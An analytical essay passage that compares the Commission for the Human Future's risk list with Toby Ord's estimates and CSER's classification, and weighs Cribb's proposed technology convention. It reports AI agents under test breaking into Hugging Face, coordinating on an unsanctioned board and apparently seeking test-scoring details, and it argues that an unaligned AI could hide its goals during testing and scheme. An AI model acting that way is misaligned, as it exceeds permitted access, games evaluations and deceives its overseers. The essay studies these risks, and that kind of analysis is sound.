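The review body Cribb called for in July 2025 now has a partial counterpart. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts are to bring together research on AI's risks and opportunities, much as the IPCC does for climate. The panel covers only one of Cribb's technologies and cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. A body with that power would face strong opposition. Marien quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, who told other governments in September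 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

### What the remedies leave out

Events have also moved closer to the danger that Cribb described in 2017 and later left out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

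The break-in was far from a threat to human survival, but it resembled the middle step of Armstrong's argument, in which a system takes something it was not given because that helps with its task. Cribb's remedies would have done little to prevent it. A scientist can sincerely promise to do no harm and still build a system that behaves unexpectedly. A ban on killer robots would not cover software built for general use, and a right to redress helps only after the damage is done.

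The convention might do more, since independent experts could examine a system before its release. They would still need a reliable way to predict its behavior. Aviation authorities can certify aircraft because engineers have spent a century learning how wings and engines fail. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of advanced AI, and a system that behaves well in a test may behave badly elsewhere.

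The main gap in Cribb's programme is therefore technical research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, which the signatories of the 2015 letter had asked for. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which Marien summarises, is an agreed set of priorities for such work. It covers how to assess a system's risks, give it the intended goals, make it robust, and monitor it and intervene while it runs. Cribb's convention could fund this research or require developers to show its results, but his description of it includes neither measure.

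### The case for regulating technologies together

Cribb would probably reply that rules for AI alone miss the larger problem. He thinks dealing with one technology and one country at a time is futile. New inventions appear faster than governments can write laws for them, and companies can lobby those governments or move to a country with weaker rules. By the time the harm is undeniable, whole economies depend on the product, as happened with fossil fuels.

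This argument combines two proposals that need not go together. The danger that companies will move abroad is a reason for international rules, but those rules could cover a single technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of the most successful environmental treaties, dealt only with substances that damage the ozone layer.

A better reason for looking at technologies as a group is that some dangers come from combining them. In his book, Cribb imagines drones that spread a virus engineered to attack people with particular genes. A regulator responsible only for aircraft, or only for laboratories, might miss this threat. A general body could also watch for inventions that have no regulator yet, and apply lessons from one field to another, such as the need for independent testing.

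Cribb's convention would be difficult to apply because the technologies on the list behave very differently. Anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it in minutes, while a dangerous virus needs a laboratory and plastic waste builds up over decades. Inspectors for one technology would know little about the others. The convention would also have to assess "all technologies", so reviewing thousands of harmless products could leave little time for the few dangerous ones.

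The convention's timing is a further problem. Cribb wants society to control a technology before it does any harm, but at that stage people know least about what the harm will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is difficult to change, a dilemma the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A workable version of the convention might therefore screen new technologies broadly and pass the most dangerous to specialised bodies with powers of their own. AI would still need its own rules, inspectors and research.

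## How the list compares with Ord's and CSER's classifications

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, a few weeks before the Commission's report. Like the Commission, Ord believes humanity is in unusual danger from its own actions, but he thinks AI is more likely to ruin humanity's future than all the other dangers combined. Two years earlier, researchers at CSER, the Cambridge centre, had proposed a different approach, sorting catastrophes by how they unfold.

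### Ord's definition and estimates

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. The Commission's definition of an existential risk covers only extinction. Ord would count a regime that used AI surveillance to stay in power forever as an existential catastrophe, even if it killed no one, but not a pandemic that killed half of humanity if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

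Ord divides the risks into natural, anthropogenic and future ones. The natural risks are asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The anthropogenic risks, which people already create, are nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. The future risks come mainly from technologies still in development, and the chief ones are engineered pandemics and unaligned AI.

The natural risks must be small, because humans have survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion (0.99²⁰⁰⁰). No such record exists for nuclear weapons or AI, so Ord has to rely much more on judgement. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear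 war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all risks combined. These estimates already allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks.

On these estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overestimated AI and underestimated climate change by that much, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause one. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, doubts that anyone can be so precise on this subject. If the AI figure were ten times too high and the climate figure ten times too low, the two risks would be equal. The comparison also leaves out lesser disasters. Climate change could kill millions of people without causing an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

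Ord has a separate term, risk factor, for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. He measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. His main example is war between great powers, which could push governments to develop and use dangerous technologies with less care. He guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if no such war could happen this century. A tenth of his total of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for climate change, so a risk factor can matter more than a danger that could destroy humanity's future directly.

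Ord reviewed his estimates in February 2024, in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions pathway. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for disarmament work. He saw big changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved far.

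### CSER's three questions

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues ask three questions about any catastrophe: which critical system fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the cells of the body, ecosystems, electricity networks and the food supply.

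Harm can spread through air and water, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and persuasive ideas. Prevention can fail for reasons ranging from one person's short-term thinking to weak international monitoring. In an asteroid strike, for example, people might lack the technology to deflect the asteroid. Dust would then spread through the atmosphere and block sunlight, which would ruin the food system.

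A supervolcano or a nuclear war could block sunlight in the same way. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider ways of producing food without sunlight, which would help after any of the three. This is a more useful version of the Commission's claim that the threats interlock, because it identifies a shared effect and a remedy for it. The classification does not rank the risks, though. Avin and colleagues accept that a remedy for several disasters may still be a poor choice if it is expensive or the disasters are very unlikely.

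When Avin and colleagues republished the paper in a 2024 anthology, they noted that it had provided a framework for much of CSER's research. The centre's researchers study dangers such as AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and volcanoes, but also how global systems create and amplify risks. One example of this systems research is *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues. Nine of its twelve authors were at CSER.

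### Sorting the ten threats

The table shows where the Commission's threats fit in the other two schemes. Ord has no separate entries for food, chemical pollution or the failure to act, so their labels here come from applying his definitions. The last column gives the nearest of Avin and colleagues' eight example scenarios, or the part of their scheme where the threat belongs.

| The Commission's threat | Ord's category | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Avin and colleagues |
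|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | Existential risk, under other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 for all such damage | No example |
| Ecosystems and extinction | Existential risk, under other environmental damage | Included above | Ecosystem collapse |
| Population growth | Existential risk, under other environmental damage | Included above | No example |
| Global warming | Existential risk | 1 in 1,000 | Sudden warming after geoengineering stops |
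| Chemical pollution | Probably a risk factor | None | No example |
| Food insecurity | Risk factor | None | A critical system |
| Nuclear and other weapons | Existential risk | 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war | Nuclear war |
| Pandemics | Existential risk | 1 in 30 engineered; 1 in 10,000 natural | Natural and engineered pandemics |
| Uncontrolled technologies | Existential risk | 1 in 10 for unaligned AI | Weaponised AI |
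| Failure to understand and act | Risk factor | None | A failure of prevention |
| *Not on the list:* asteroids and comets | Existential risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | Asteroid impact |
| *Not on the list:* supervolcanoes | Existential risk | 1 in 10,000 | Super-eruption |
| *Not on the list:* unforeseen man-made dangers | Existential risk | 1 in 30 | No example |

Ord's figures put the combined existential risk from resources, ecosystems, population, climate and nuclear war at about 3 in 1,000. Unaligned AI and engineered pandemics together carry about 44 times that risk. Most of the Commission's list consists of dangers that Ord considers serious but unlikely to end humanity's prospects.

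On these estimates, it hardly matters that the Commission leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes. Its omission of unforeseen dangers matters more, though its broad entry for new technologies would cover some of them. Ord has no separate entry for food, which is more of a problem for anyone planning a response, because famine would cause most of the deaths in several of his catastrophes.

Avin and colleagues' questions also help explain why the Commission's threats seem so connected. A nuclear war can start a catastrophe, the food supply is a system the catastrophe can destroy, and a failure to act can be a reason nobody prevented it. The Commission lists all three as separate threats, although they could be parts of a single disaster.

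### One AI scenario in three schemes

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines a disaster in 2040 that shows how the schemes differ. By then, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust one another cannot organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

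Most of this would fit the Commission's list. AI would fall under uncontrolled technologies, the fake media under misinformation and the failure to act, and some of the fighting under weapons of mass destruction. The Commission would advise tackling these threats together.

Avin and colleagues' questions give more guidance. The electricity supply fails first, then systems that depend on it, such as healthcare. The attack spreads through digital networks, and false stories spread from person to person. Prevention fails because the grids are insecure and governments have no workable plan for a joint response. A government could respond by separating parts of the grid, keeping backup power for hospitals and arranging help from other countries in advance.

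Ord would count the disaster as an existential catastrophe only if civilisation could not recover, though a recoverable disaster might make one more likely. It is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI includes unrecoverable disasters of this kind. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control for its own ends, although he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow transfer of power to machines. Aird points out that the estimate might also cover AI systems that make terrible mistakes, obey malicious people or destabilise nuclear strategy.

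Kasirzadeh calls a sudden AI takeover a decisive risk. The 2040 scenario is an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The Commission for the Human Future attributes similar harms to AI, including false news, manipulated elections, surveillance and growing inequality, but the editors do not explain how these could build up to such a collapse. Their report leaves out decisive risk.

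Kasirzadeh doesn't convincingly show that the harm would be irreversible, either. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the rapid global disruption from COVID-19. That explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies the pandemic disrupted recovered within a few years. Accumulative harm is more plausible as a catastrophic risk, in the Commission's sense, than as an existential one.

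### Should AI have its own entry?

If Ord's estimates are even roughly right, AI accounts for more than half of all existential risk, but the Commission includes it as only part of one entry. That would be a good reason to give AI its own entry, though other careful forecasters have made very different estimates.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in the risks and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers' summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

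The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons and had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither persuaded the other much. If informed people still differ eightfold after months of discussion, a single figure for AI deserves little confidence. Ord's 1 in 10 is not directly comparable, because he counts permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction and looks slightly further ahead.

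More recent evidence suggests that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* covers the first 38 of the 172 forecasting questions to be resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

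Anyone who thought AI was safe because progress would be slow should now be more worried. But the results do not show who is right about extinction. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the best short-term forecasters did not hold distinctive views about long-term risk.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the way the field makes such comparisons. Kemp is the Cambridge researcher who took part in the Commission's webinar. They write that Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful guide to existential risk. They also fear that a number like 1 in 6 looks more scientific to the public than it is. They think the line between direct risks and risk factors depends too much on whether someone can tell a complete story about how everyone dies. Such stories are easier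 to invent for a future AI than for climate change, where extensive data limits speculation.

Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they might respond. This question is closer to the Commission's interest in connected threats. It also resembles Ord's own way of measuring risk factors, and answering it would still require rough guesses about probability. The shortage of data on advanced AI does not show that it is safe. Cremer and Kemp give good reasons to distrust the claim that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as climate change, but they do not show that AI can share an entry with nanotechnology. They criticise Ord for favouring research on aligned AI over delaying or stopping AI development, but delaying or stopping it would also require rules specific to AI.

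A better argument for a separate entry is that unaligned AI could work against the people trying to control it. A capable AI system with the wrong goal might hide its intentions during testing, choose the weakest critical system to attack and change its plan when people respond. Viruses and climate change can't plan in this way. Terrorists and hostile governments can, but people have long experience of human motives and can often bargain with them or deter them, whereas the makers of an unaligned AI might not know what its goal was.

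This argument looked weaker a few years ago. When Ord wrote his book, the leading systems were agents trained to beat opponents at games. In his 2024 talk, he noted that language models were not inherently agents, so his main scenario no longer applied to them directly. But he expected people to build powerful agents from them, and developers have since done so. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord discussed how further training had led language models to pursue goals and even scheme.

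The Commission already treats nuclear weapons separately from other powerful technologies, giving them their own entry, chapter and proposed remedies. It could do the same for AI without losing AI's links to the other threats. Critics might reply that biotechnology would then need an entry too, and that the list would keep growing. The Commission could avoid this by putting engineered viruses under pandemics and keeping the general technology entry for nanotechnology and unforeseen inventions.

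An AI entry would need to cover both of Kasirzadeh's types of risk, because they call for different remedies. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, separate bodies would monitor different parts of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole system. One type is easy to overlook. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about the chance that AI will "directly" cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, which might exclude a war or famine to which AI had contributed over many years.
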